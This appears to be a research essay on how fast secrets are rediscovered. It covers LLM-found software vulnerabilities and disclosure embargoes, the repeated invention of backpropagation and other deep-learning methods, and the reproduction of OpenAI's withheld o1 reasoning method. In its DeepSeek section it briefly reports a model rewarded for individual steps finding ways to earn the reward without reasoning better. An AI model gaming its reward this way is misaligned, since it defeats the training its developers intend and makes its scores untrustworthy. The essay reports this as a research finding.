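Because rediscovery rates differ, embargoes protected some flaws much better than others even before AI. An embargo is an agreed period, often ninety days, in which the finder and the maker keep a vulnerability private while the maker repairs it. At RAND's rate, the chance that an outsider finds and discloses the flaw within ninety days is about 1.4 per cent. For Android, the chance was already about 13 per cent after one month.

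### What maintainers saw in 2026

Neither study covers searches by large language models (LLMs), which now find large numbers of vulnerabilities. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla credited Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview with finding 271 vulnerabilities in a single Firefox release. In 2025 Mozilla shipped 20 to 30 security fixes a month.

Maintainers, the people who look after a program's code, soon began to wonder whether such findings could stay private. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, an April message to a public security mailing list, Stanley (2026) complained of an unending flood of reports from researchers using LLMs. He was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find what an LLM had found, and to stop handling such reports under embargo. Bachmeyer (2026) agreed, reasoning that an LLM will give similar answers to people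 who ask similar questions.

Other maintainers replied that they had seen flaws reported more than once. Lang (2026), writing from an address at the Linux company Red Hat, said that several independent groups using LLMs were reporting the same flaw during the embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a repair (Greg KH 2026). Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs were reported more than once.

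If Bagnall is right, Samba's rate is more than twice the 12.7 per cent that Herr and colleagues found. But his figure is one maintainer's impression of one program, and it does not separate reports made with AI from the rest. Some duplicates also arrive too late to show that an embargo would have failed. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing ...* describes maintainers pointing reporters to fixes merged weeks earlier. A late report shows that a flaw is easy to find, but the reporter might not have found it while it was still secret.

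Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, took the strongest position, calling bugs found by AI "pretty much by definition not secret" in a May 2026 message quoted in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great but they're making the security ...* (2026). He thought handling them on a private list made duplication worse, because reporters could not see what others had already sent.

The Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, the project's instructions for reporters, now requires anyone who used AI to help find a bug to treat it as public. The security team's reason is that, in its experience, several researchers find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". Reporters must still withhold the code that triggers the flaw, and give it to maintainers privately if they ask. When a bug really is undisclosed, the team may delay releasing a finished fix for up to seven days, or fourteen in exceptional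 cases, but only so that others can test it and prepare to release it together.

The rule and the mailing-list messages are not independent evidence. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* names the kernel developer Willy Tarreau as the author of the new text. Tarreau (2026) had already argued on the mailing list that embargoes leave users exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem. He also thought the model's strength mattered little, since a determined attacker could run a small model several times.

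One contributor to the list, posting as ROI AI (2026), had sent about a dozen AI-assisted reports to one project, and nobody had called any of them invalid or a duplicate. If a third of bugs had a second finder, the chance that none of twelve did would be less than 1 per cent. At the older rate of 12.7 per cent it would be about 20 per cent, which fits the figures from 2017 quite well. But other people may have reported some of the same bugs later, and a maintainer has little reason to tell the first reporter when a second report arrives.

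ROI AI also objected that the OpenStack project had made one of the reports public, and said it would not have submitted the report had it known this would happen. If other researchers feel the same, maintainers may hear of fewer flaws if embargoes end. Bachmeyer answered that a reporter cannot know who else has used the same tool and told nobody. This is a good reason not to rely on the absence of duplicate reports, but it also means that nobody can measure how many attackers have found the same flaws.

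### A second report after nine hours

*AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, by Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2026), describes a much shorter gap between independent reports of the same flaw. At the end of April 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in the Linux kernel called Copy Fail. Hyunwoo Kim saw that the fixes were insufficient and reported a related flaw in the code that handles encrypted network traffic. Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported the related flaw nine hours later. Kaufman thinks long embargoes used to work because others were unlikely to notice a flaw during the embargo, and that this is no longer true because so many groups are now searching with AI.

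But Copy Fail and its repair were a public clue available to both men. They had prompted Kim to look at the problem and could have prompted Chen as well. Theori, the company that found Copy Fail with its own AI tool, had found more vulnerabilities in the same area of the kernel, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug*.

Kim's patch may have been another clue. A timeline by the security company Reconix shows that the patch appeared on a public mailing list on 30 April, the day Kim reported the flaw, but does not give the hour. Neither Kaufman nor Reconix explains what led Chen to the flaw. If Chen had seen Kim's patch, he was reproducing a known result. If he had seen only the Copy Fail repair, he rediscovered the flaw, but with a hint that would not exist for an isolated flaw. The nine hours are therefore a poor guide to how soon a flaw is rediscovered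 when nothing has drawn attention to it.

The embargo ended at least partly because the repair was public. Kim had planned to disclose the details on 12 May, but someone else published an exploit for the flaw on 7 May. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, a researcher posting as SiCk (2026) said he had built one of the circulating exploits without a leak, working from the repair, which was already in a public copy of the kernel's code.

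Linux developers often repair security flaws in the open without mentioning that they affect security, hoping that nobody will notice one change among thousands. AI makes this less safe. Kaufman gave one such repair to three models, and all three identified it as a security fix. When he gave them only the changed code, without the description, one rated it as certainly a security fix, one as probably and one as probably not. He ran each test once and warns against reading much into the comparison.

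Bagnall drew a different lesson from the same development. If attackers can use an LLM to work out a flaw from its patch, it becomes more important for everyone to receive the patch at the same time, which requires some private coordination beforehand. A short embargo can provide time for that coordination, even when others are likely to rediscover the flaw soon.

### Giving models the vulnerable file

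Two experiments in 2026 tested directly whether models can find known vulnerabilities again. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) used 95 published vulnerabilities from eight projects, including OpenSSL and the download tool curl. The researchers' company, AISLE, credits its own AI system with finding them. Ten small, inexpensive models each examined the unrepaired code four times, with and without a short model-written briefing about it. A more capable model graded the answers, accepting one only if the code, the cause, the conditions for an attack and the harm all matched the published vulnerability.

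The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws in its four attempts, and all ten models together found 85. Each model found about 12 to 20 more flaws in four attempts than in one. Dividing four attempts among different models found 68 on average, slightly more than using the best model for all four. These results support Tarreau's claim that persistence can make up for a weak model, though only up to a point.

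Simecek and colleagues told the models which one to seven files to examine, which an outsider would not know. Searching everything need not be expensive. Four passes by the best model cost $128, or about 34 cents per examination, so one pass over 3,000 similar pieces of code would cost around $1,000. Checking the results would take far more work. Even with the right files, the models reported three or four separate problems for every known flaw they found.

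The choice of flaws also favoured the models. AISLE tested them on flaws it had found itself, so an AI system had already found every one. A flaw that a person found by hand, after AI tools had missed it, might be much harder for a model to find again.

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) reports much weaker results for six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, found in the operating systems OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux and in the video software FFmpeg. Three models each made three attempts at every flaw, again with the vulnerable file supplied, and 6 of the 54 attempts found the right one. GPT-5.5 succeeded five times, a model labelled Claude Opus 4.7 once, and Kimi K2 never. The successes covered only two of the six flaws. The models often settled early on other suspicious-looking code in the same file.

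David and Gervais report results for Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier they list, claude-opus-4-20250514, belongs to Claude Opus 4, an earlier model from May 2025, so they may have tested that model instead. If they did, its single success in 18 attempts is weak evidence of what searchers could do in 2026.

The two tests disagree less than their success rates suggest. HoF-Bench's 68 per cent is for the best of ten models over four attempts, while David and Gervais's 11 per cent is the average for three models with one attempt each. The best of those three, GPT-5.5, found two of its six targets, or 33 per cent. The programming language matters too. All six Mythos-linked flaws were in low-level software written in C, and small models did much worse on C in HoF-Bench's results with the briefing.

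| Language | Flaws | Found by the median model | Found by the best model | Missed by every model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 9 |

The median model's 31 per cent for C is close to GPT-5.5's 33 per cent, although six flaws are too few for the similarity to be strong evidence. Both experiments suggest that someone using a single model on the right file would often miss a given flaw in C code. They do not measure how long that flaw would stay secret if thousands of people were searching.

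### Flaws that every model finds and flaws that none finds

AI models can fail on the same problems, just as research teams do when they share an approach. In HoF-Bench, all ten models found the same 21 flaws when given the briefing, and all ten missed another 11. Based on their scores, we would expect fewer than one flaw in either group if each model's successes had been independent of the others'. Eighteen of the 21 flaws that every model found were in JavaScript or PHP, and nine of the 11 that every model missed were in C.

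More capable models show a similar pattern. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them on 265 real code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into programs such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The four best models each found about three quarters of the flaws. With scores like these, all eight models would almost never miss the same flaw if their misses were independent, but all eight missed 23.

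In 68 per cent of the misses, the model pointed to a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. A person who followed up such a report might still find the real problem, so counting only exact matches may underestimate the chance of rediscovery.

Those tests gave the models a starting point. Zhang and colleagues instead had five AI agents look for vulnerabilities in 13 Android apps without showing them which part was at fault. Together the agents found 19 distinct flaws, four of which were found by all five. Three flaws accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs. But when the agents had only the finished app, not its source code, three of the five each found a flaw that no other agent did.

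The overlap could mean that the models share blind spots, perhaps from training on similar material, or that some flaws are harder for anyone to find. HoF-Bench offers slight evidence that difficulty alone doesn't explain the overlap, since AISLE's system had found the 11 flaws that all ten small models missed. To separate the two explanations properly, researchers would have to test whether skilled people miss the same flaws.

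Whatever causes the overlap, it matters to anyone keeping a flaw secret. If a widely available model found the flaw on its first attempt, many others have probably found it or soon will, and the kernel's rule makes sense. If the finder needed a restricted model or weeks of work by hand, the rule may be too pessimistic. Yang and colleagues found that on flaws few other models could find, the four best models succeeded about half the time, while each of the other four found at most one in five. Who has access to the best models therefore makes a considerable difference on those harder flaws, contrary to Tarreau's view.

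But such protection can disappear suddenly. A new model may find flaws that every earlier model missed, and everyone with access to it can find them at about the same time. Going by RAND's figure, someone holding 200 secret vulnerabilities would expect to lose about eleven in a year. If a new model could find 30 per cent of them, the holder might lose sixty within weeks of its release, including some that had been safe for a decade.

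## Repeated invention of backpropagation and other deep learning methods

Between the 1960s and the 1980s, people repeatedly invented backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, without knowing that others had done so. They published in different fields, gave the method different names, and sometimes didn't hear of each other for years. Repeated discoveries of a software flaw are easier to notice because people usually report the flaw to the same company, which can see that the reports match.

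### What backpropagation does

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units. Adjustable numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between units. Training changes the weights to reduce the network's error, which requires knowing how much a small change in each weight would affect the error.

Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input, 2, by a first weight of 3 to get a middle value of 6. It then multiplies the 6 by a second weight of 0.5 to get an output of 3. The right answer is 2. If the error is the square of the difference, it is 1. Backpropagation starts at the error and works back:

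- The error changes 2 times as fast as the output, because the slope of a square is twice the difference.
- The output changes 6 times as fast as the second weight, so the error changes 2 × 6 = 12 times as fast as that weight.
- The output changes 0.5 times as fast as the middle value, so the error changes 2 × 0.5 = 1 times as fast as the middle value.
- The middle value changes 2 times as fast as the first weight, so the error changes 1 × 2 = 2 times as fast as the first weight.

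Multiplying rates in this way is the chain rule of calculus, which Leibniz wrote down in 1676. Backpropagation applies it efficiently by calculating the step from the error to the output once and using the result for both weights. In a network with a million weights, changing each weight separately and rerunning the network would take a million extra runs. Working backwards gives all million rates with about as much computation as a few runs. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, quotes a 1982 remark by the mathematician Philip Wolfe that many people still wrongly believed the amount of computation had to grow with the number of variables.

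Who counts as an inventor of backpropagation depends on how much of the work a person must have done. Some claimants had the backward calculation but never applied it to neural networks. Others applied it to networks but did not show that the networks learned anything useful.

### Control theory, chemical plants and rounding errors

Control theorists study how to steer a system, such as a rocket, towards a goal. By the early 1960s they were working backwards from the outcome to calculate how a change in the controls at each earlier moment would affect it. Henry Kelley published such a method in 1960 and Arthur Bryson in 1961. In 1962 Stuart Dreyfus derived it more simply, using only the chain rule.

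Unlike modern backpropagation, these control theory methods passed information from each stage only to the one before and did not explicitly handle links that skip a stage, according to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014). They also did not reduce computation when most units had few connections. Schmidhuber acknowledges that these extensions may have seemed obvious to the control theorists.

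Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, devised a general version of backpropagation in 1970 while studying how small rounding errors in a long computer calculation affect the final result. His method, now called the reverse mode of automatic differentiation, works for any sequence of differentiable operations. He described it in his master's thesis, in Finnish, and published some of the results in English in 1976. According to Griewank, Linnainmaa did not promote it as a way to calculate rates of change with little computation, and few people noticed it.

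Griewank lists several other people who discovered the method. Gerardi Ostrowski used it in models of chemical processes about five years before Linnainmaa, though the publication Griewank cites dates from 1971. Bernt Speelpenning found it in 1980 while trying to make a computer generate efficient code. Griewank himself found it again in the summer of 1987, when a colleague challenged him to name a function whose rates of change could not be calculated with about as little computation as the function itself. *Nature* had published the most famous paper on backpropagation less than a year earlier. *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) calls automatic differentiation "perhaps one of the most rediscovered ideas in the scientific literature".

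### Why neural network researchers missed it

While control theorists were using the backward calculation, researchers who badly wanted to train networks with several layers could not find a way to do it. Liu's *backstory of backpropagation* draws on interviews in which many of these researchers described what they had tried.

Frank Rosenblatt wrote in 1962 of "back-propagating" errors through a network, but he meant improvised rules for guessing what the middle units should have done. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff used the slope of the error to train a single unit in the early 1960s, then tried for years to train two layers together without success. Widrow said they would have given their "eye teeth" for something like backpropagation.

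Early neural network researchers failed to find backpropagation largely because their units, like the standard model of a nerve cell, either fired or didn't. The output of such a unit jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold and is flat everywhere else, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect and gives no guidance on how to adjust it. Backpropagation needs units whose output changes smoothly. Researchers had the means to use smooth units in 1960, but almost everyone in the field assumed that units had to be all-or-nothing. More researchers of the same kind would have helped little, whereas one control theorist with an interest in the brain might have solved the problem at once.

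### Werbos

Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, dropped the assumption that a neuron's output must be either 0 or 1. He developed backpropagation for networks around 1971 and credited the idea to Sigmund Freud, who had described emotional charge flowing backwards along a chain of associations. In an interview that Liu quotes, Werbos recalled explaining units with smoothly varying output to the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who replied that everybody knew a neuron was "a 1-0 spike generator".

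Werbos's thesis committee first doubted that the method would work and later told him it was too trivial for a Harvard doctorate. Werbos said one of the doubters was Larry Ho, who had written a well-known control theory textbook with Bryson. If Werbos remembered this correctly, even an expert on the control theory version of the method did not see its value for neural networks. Werbos had studied control as a secondary subject for his master's degree, so he may have owed more to that field than his story about Freud suggests.

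Werbos finally described backpropagation in *Beyond Regression*, his 1974 thesis on political forecasting. The computer scientist Laveen Kanal borrowed a copy in 1975 and let it get buried under other papers. Kanal later wondered whether he would have paid more attention if the title had mentioned neural networks. In a 1982 paper, Werbos proposed using backpropagation to train neural networks.

### Rumelhart, Parker and LeCun

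That same year, the psychologist David Rumelhart found the method in California by extending Widrow's rule for training a single layer. He said in 1995 that he had "no idea" of Werbos's work when he did this. He also knew of no other precursors at the time, but later readily accepted that there had been several.

Rumelhart and his colleagues had the method but were not convinced that it was important. Geoffrey Hinton objected in 1982 that training would get stuck at settings slightly better than their neighbours but far from the best. He preferred his own invention, the Boltzmann machine, and worked on it for more than a year before trying backpropagation seriously. At a meeting in 1983, Rumelhart had slides ready on backpropagation and another method, and chose to present the other method. When Hinton asked for a volunteer from his research group to program backpropagation, none of the ten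 students came forward, so he did it himself in a weekend. In his first test the weights looked wrong, and he nearly gave up before noticing that the network's error was zero.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published their paper on backpropagation in *Nature* in 1986. David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France had each published closely related work the year before. Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's work only after its own discovery, and Werbos's work was little known until Parker came across it.

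Parker and LeCun published three years after Rumelhart's discovery. In that time, Rumelhart had told colleagues about it but published nothing. This gap may not show how long an unpublished result takes to be rediscovered, because Werbos's paper was in print for most of that time, and Parker and LeCun may have had the idea well before they published it.

### Who gets the credit

Popular accounts often credit backpropagation to the 1986 paper, and especially to Hinton. Synced (2020) quotes a Reddit post in which Hinton says press reports that he invented it are "completely wrong". Synced still credits the paper with the method's name and its general use in neural networks. But Rosenblatt had used nearly the same name for a different method in 1962, and Werbos had proposed using backpropagation in neural networks by 1982.

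In *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks*, Schmidhuber (2022) credits Linnainmaa with first publishing backpropagation and Werbos with applying it to neural networks. He describes the 1986 paper as an experimental analysis of a known method and criticises researchers who republished the method in the 1980s without citing earlier work. Griewank names no single inventor. He puts Ostrowski ahead of Linnainmaa because he counts from when people had the idea, whereas Schmidhuber counts from publication. Liu gives Linnainmaa "priority but no paternity" and favours Werbos, because Werbos had the method early and later neural network researchers took it up from him.

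Schmidhuber is right that Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis contained the full backward calculation. Someone who understood it at the time could have used it to train a network, although Schmidhuber estimates that computing power was about a thousand times more expensive then than in 1985. But Linnainmaa was studying rounding errors, and nobody reading about those had reason to think of neural networks. Sixteen years of publications had not given other people a reason to use the method. The 1986 paper did, by showing that the middle layers of a trained network develop useful representations of their own.

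*Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) attributes the separation between neural network research and the rest of computer science to the years when neural networks were out of favour. That separation may explain why neural network researchers did not know about automatic differentiation, but it doesn't explain why Griewank, who worked on the mathematics of optimisation, rediscovered in 1987 a method that had just become famous in a neighbouring field.

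This history gives anyone withholding a training method a reason to search other fields before assuming it is secret. The mathematics may already be in print under another name, where an outsider could find it. But the history also suggests that such a publication may do little to spread the method until somebody connects it to the right problem.

### Other methods found more than once

Several other deep learning methods have more than one claimed inventor:

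- The Hopfield network stores patterns and, when given a damaged pattern, settles into the stored one it most resembles. Shun-ichi Amari published a network of this kind in 1972, William Little a related one in 1974 and John Hopfield his in 1982.
- Linear attention is a cheaper form of the Transformer's way of relating the words in a text to each other. akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, argues that its core calculation was already present in Schmidhuber's "fast weight programmers" of the early 1990s. A 2021 paper by Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber set out the correspondence.
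- The variational autoencoder learns to compress data into a few random quantities and to generate new examples from them. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling posted a paper on it in December 2013, and Danilo Rezende and colleagues posted theirs the next month.
- Skip connections carry signals past some of a network's layers, which makes very deep networks trainable. Schmidhuber's group published the Highway Network in May 2015, and a team at Microsoft published ResNet that December.
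- Scaling laws predict how a model's error falls as the model, its training data or its computing budget grows. Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu reported such patterns in 2017, and Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI did so in 2020.
- Flow matching trains a network to turn random noise into an image by learning which way to move at each moment. Three teams posted nearly equivalent methods in the autumn of 2022.
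- Speculative decoding speeds up a large language model by letting a small one draft several words, which the large one then checks together. Google Research and DeepMind, both owned by Google's parent company, posted papers on it about two months apart.

| Method | First | Later | Lag | Did the later team work independently? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield network | 1972 | 1974, 1982 | 2 and 10 years | Unclear |
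| Linear attention | 1991 | June 2020 | about 29 years | Unclear |
| Variational autoencoder | 20 December 2013 | 16 January 2014 | 27 days | Yes, according to Kingma and Welling |
| Skip connections | May 2015 | December 2015 | 7 months | Doubtful, since the ResNet paper cites Highway Networks |
| Scaling laws | 1 December 2017 | 23 January 2020 | about 2 years 2 months | No, the OpenAI paper cites Baidu's |
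| Flow matching | 7 September 2022 | 30 September and 6 October 2022 | 23 and 29 days | Apparently |
| Speculative decoding | 30 November 2022 | 2 February 2023 | 64 days | Apparently, but within one corporate group |

Dates from 2013 onwards are for the first public version of each paper. Only the variational autoencoder, flow matching and speculative decoding are reasonably good examples of independent invention. Even in these cases, the teams had a great deal in common. All three flow matching papers built on recent work on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Both speculative decoding papers followed a 2018 Google method for predicting several words at once.

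Some of the matches are also inexact. Little's network updates all its units at once, while Hopfield's updates them one at a time. Schmidhuber describes ResNet as a Highway Network with its gates left open, but the gates were central to the Highway Network's design, and ResNet's users did not need them. The OpenAI and Baidu teams disagreed about how much extra data a larger model needs, so a company that knew only one team's scaling laws would have divided its budget differently depending on which team's it knew.

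### Whether the lags have become shorter

The older lags in the table are years or decades. Excluding the scaling laws, where the later team had read the earlier paper, three of the four most recent lags are under three months. Faster rediscovery may partly explain this trend, but the table would show one even if rediscovery had not become faster.

Recent methods, like the later inventions on Potter's list, are too new to have long lags. A method from the autumn of 2022 can have a lag of at most about four years so far, so the table could not include a repeat like Hopfield's, which came ten years after Amari.

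Quick publication has also removed many of the longer lags between independent discoveries. Researchers now post papers online as soon as they finish them, and rivals often read them within days. If every rival still working on a problem reads the first paper within a month, no independent rediscovery can come more than a month after it, even if some rivals would have needed another three years. Recent lags may therefore reflect how soon rivals read the first paper rather than how long they would have taken without it.

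As the field grows, rediscovery gets faster because there are more teams, even if no single team becomes quicker. Someone keeping a method secret should worry if the gap between discoveries shortens for this reason, but not if it shortens because publication is faster.

Short lags were also common when the field was small. Kaoru Nakano published a learning network with loops in 1972, the same year as Amari. Linnainmaa and Werbos arrived at backpropagation within about a year of each other, and Parker and LeCun published in the same year. A fair test of the trend would take a set of methods from each decade and count how many had a second independent inventor within, say, two years. It would also use dates from notebooks and computer files, since methods are sometimes published long after they are invented. Rediscovery has probably become faster because many more people are looking, but the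 table cannot show by how much.

### What published methods can show about secret ones

Nearly all these inventors published, so the gaps between their inventions do not measure how long a secret would last. People who had read Werbos or Amari had no reason to invent the method again, and those who did reinvent it hadn't read them. If the first version had been kept secret, the people who read it might have invented it themselves, sooner than Rumelhart or Hopfield did.

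Publication may also have helped people who never saw the original paper. Rumelhart started from Widrow's published rule, and the flow matching teams all read the same papers on diffusion. Outsiders would still have this kind of help if an organisation withheld only its latest step. The lags could therefore be longer or shorter than the time a secret would last, and the dates alone don't show which.

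Part of Werbos's work was withheld against his wishes, which brings it closer to a test of whether suppression works. After his doctorate he wrote a report for the US Defense Department that described backpropagation in detail. He said that officials blocked its distribution because its findings on forecasting conflict embarrassed them. Readers of a 1978 journal article learned that a technique called "dynamic feedback" could calculate all the rates of change in a single sweep, but not how it worked, because the appendix explaining it was left out for lack of space. Knowing that the method existed should have made it easier to reproduce, but Rumelhart, one of the people who could have used the hint, never heard of it.

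Werbos then moved to the Energy Department, where he applied backpropagation to a model of the natural gas market that contained loops. The department considered the results too politically sensitive to publish until about 1986, and his paper appeared in 1988. Werbos did this work after 1978, and Luis Almeida and Fernando Pineda published methods for training networks with loops in 1987, at most nine years later. The officials wanted to hide his findings about the gas model, and they withheld the training method only because it was in the same report.

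## How fast withheld AI methods are found again

AI companies now withhold training methods on purpose, which most of the inventors of backpropagation did not do. The clearest recent case is OpenAI's o1. OpenAI launched it in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. About four months later, two Chinese companies described methods that gave similar results.

### What rivals knew and what they tried

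o1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Weaxs (2025), in *A Brief Look at Chain of Thought and Reinforcement Learning*, summarises what the launch made public. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and o1 spent extra computing power while answering. Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly what went into it. They did not know what OpenAI had rewarded or what problems it had used for training.

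Much of the groundwork was already published. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) cites work from 2022 on prompting models to reason in steps, and a method from the same year that trained a model on its own solutions that reached the right answer. Other researchers had rewarded each correct step, or searched through many possible continuations as a chess program does. DeepSeek, the company behind R1, had published its own reinforcement learning algorithm in 2024. But few people had used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning.

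DeepSeek's recipe turned out to be simple. The model writes sixteen answers to a question, and a program checks each final result against the known one. Leaving aside a second reward for correct formatting, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The algorithm then gives each answer a score relative to the group:

score = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four of the sixteen answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way alone, without showing it how to reason, and the model began to write longer solutions and check its own work. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

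DeepSeek reached this recipe after several failures. It first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which did not improve, and succeeded only with models of 32 billion or more. It also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, but the steps were hard to define and grade, and the model found ways to earn the reward without reasoning better. Searching through possible continuations worked badly because a text can continue in far more ways than a game of chess.

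Moonshot AI, the other Chinese company, developed much the same method. *Kimi K1.5* (Kimi team, 2025) also describes reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, without a complex search or rewards for individual steps. But according to *Kimi k1.5技术报告中文版* (2025), a Chinese translation of the team's report, Moonshot first trained its model on a small set of worked solutions, whereas R1-Zero had none. Moonshot also excluded multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the answer, while DeepSeek used 22,000 of them. These differences suggest that the two companies worked separately, although both had seen o1.

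### The allegation that DeepSeek copied OpenAI

OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, a shortcut in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. It told the *Financial Times* that it had proof, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence" but did not describe it. AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed specific evidence either.

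Guo and colleagues say that DeepSeek trained the underlying model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. They concede that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether reinforcement learning needed such answers, they applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released in August 2024, a month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3 per cent on the 2024 competition, while the ordinary version scored 7.9 per cent.

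This is good evidence that the method works without examples of o1's reasoning, though it cannot show what DeepSeek did when it built R1. It also suggests that a group with a small model specialised in mathematics could have found part of the effect before o1 appeared, even though DeepSeek's early small models failed.

The charge of distillation and DeepSeek's account could both be true. OpenAI's outputs could have improved DeepSeek's starting model without revealing how to train a reasoning model. DeepSeek would still have had to work out the training method, and its published description was detailed enough for others to use.

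### Mostly reproduction

Both Chinese companies had to find the method themselves, but OpenAI had already shown them that a working method existed and what kind of method it was. Four months is therefore a poor estimate of how long others would have taken to find o1's method if they had never heard of it.

The months before the launch are closer to a test of secrecy. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders say OpenAI had the early version, known as Q*, by November 2023 and kept it secret for about ten months. No other company released a comparable model in that time, but two did within four months of the launch.

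If the launch had made no difference and each company had been equally likely to publish at any point in those fourteen months, the chance that both would publish in the last four would have been about 8 per cent. This is weak evidence that the launch sped them up, because there are only two companies and DeepSeek's strongest base model was not ready until December 2024. DeepSeek had also been working on reinforcement learning for mathematics before o1 appeared, so it might still have found the method later without the launch.

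OpenAI may not have known how far ahead it was. Buck and Anders have heard that the company wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the technique. If so, it overestimated its rivals' progress, as the structural biologists did.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's earlier models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, show how long a company can delay others by withholding only the finished model. In February 2019 it published a description of GPT-2, a model that writes text, but held back the largest version for fear of misuse. Two computer science students from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version that August. OpenAI released its own largest version in November.

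GPT-3 took longer to replicate. OpenAI described it in May 2020 but kept the model private, and Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate replication of the same size, two years later. The researcher Ben Cottier, who studied the spread of such models in 2022, concluded that the main obstacles were the cost of computing power and a shortage of engineers who had trained models on that scale. The basic design was already public, so little of the delay came from having to rediscover it.

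The two-year figure also overstates how long OpenAI was alone. DeepMind trained a larger model, Gopher, in late 2020 but did not describe it until December 2021, so publication dates made DeepMind look about a year further behind than it was.

### How long a company's secrets last

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in Situational Awareness that AI's key algorithmic secrets will deserve the same protection as submarine blueprints. Buck and Anders doubt that AI companies have many such secrets. Buck guesses that working inside a leading company would be about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The median answer among staff Buck asked was similar.

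This is a guess about information useful for AI safety. Buck already hears a lot from friends at the companies, so an outsider without those friends would be further behind. The figure also reflects every way information gets out, including publication and gossip, so it would underestimate how long independent rediscovery takes.

Secrets could last much longer if they ended only through independent rediscovery. Suppose a company's secrets last five months on average, and three in four end because somebody leaks the method, changes jobs or publishes it, while the rest end because a rival rediscovers it. If each route has a constant and independent rate, rediscovery alone would take twenty months on average, so a company that prevented all three other kinds of loss would keep its secrets four times as long. A company that wrongly attributed those losses to rediscovery might not try to prevent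 them.

Leaks are hard to stop because a training method is often easy to pass on. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for RAND, that a company can't keep such knowledge in one protected file, as it can with a model's weights. The knowledge is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's memories, and someone can reveal some of it in a brief conversation. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a rival heard about a method or worked it out independently.

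Buck and Anders say that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla rule for dividing a computing budget before DeepMind published it in 2022, so at least two companies had withheld it. But Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so the two may have shared one discovery. The public record credits only DeepMind, and anyone relying on it would conclude that only one group had discovered the rule.

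Companies also vary in how long they hold back finished models. According to Buck and Anders, OpenAI completed the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* reported in August 2025 that OpenAI would not release a model with exceptional mathematical skill for months. Buck and Anders think competition has since shortened these delays. They expect the delays to grow again if one company gets far ahead by using its own AI systems for research, since it would feel less pressure to release anything.

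### Why a gap in capability is not a gap in method

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download and run the models. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If open developers lacked a method that closed companies relied on, we might expect a larger gap, so the estimate is some evidence that important methods don't stay secret for years.

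But a rival can catch up with a released model in much less time than the method behind it was kept secret. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 about four months after o1's launch, solving 79.8 per cent of the problems in the 2024 competition, compared with o1's 79.2 per cent. By then OpenAI had been working on the method for about fourteen months, counting from November 2023.

Distillation also makes the gap misleading, because an open developer can copy what a closed model does without learning how its maker trained it. Buck and Anders think open developers have done a lot of distillation, and that their methods are further behind than their models' scores suggest.

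Guo and colleagues, who had access to both models, measured how well distillation works. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on solutions from R1, and it scored 72.6 per cent on the 2024 competition. A model of the same size trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning scored only 47 per cent. A company that sells access to its model may therefore lose much of the benefit of a secret method even if nobody rediscovers it.

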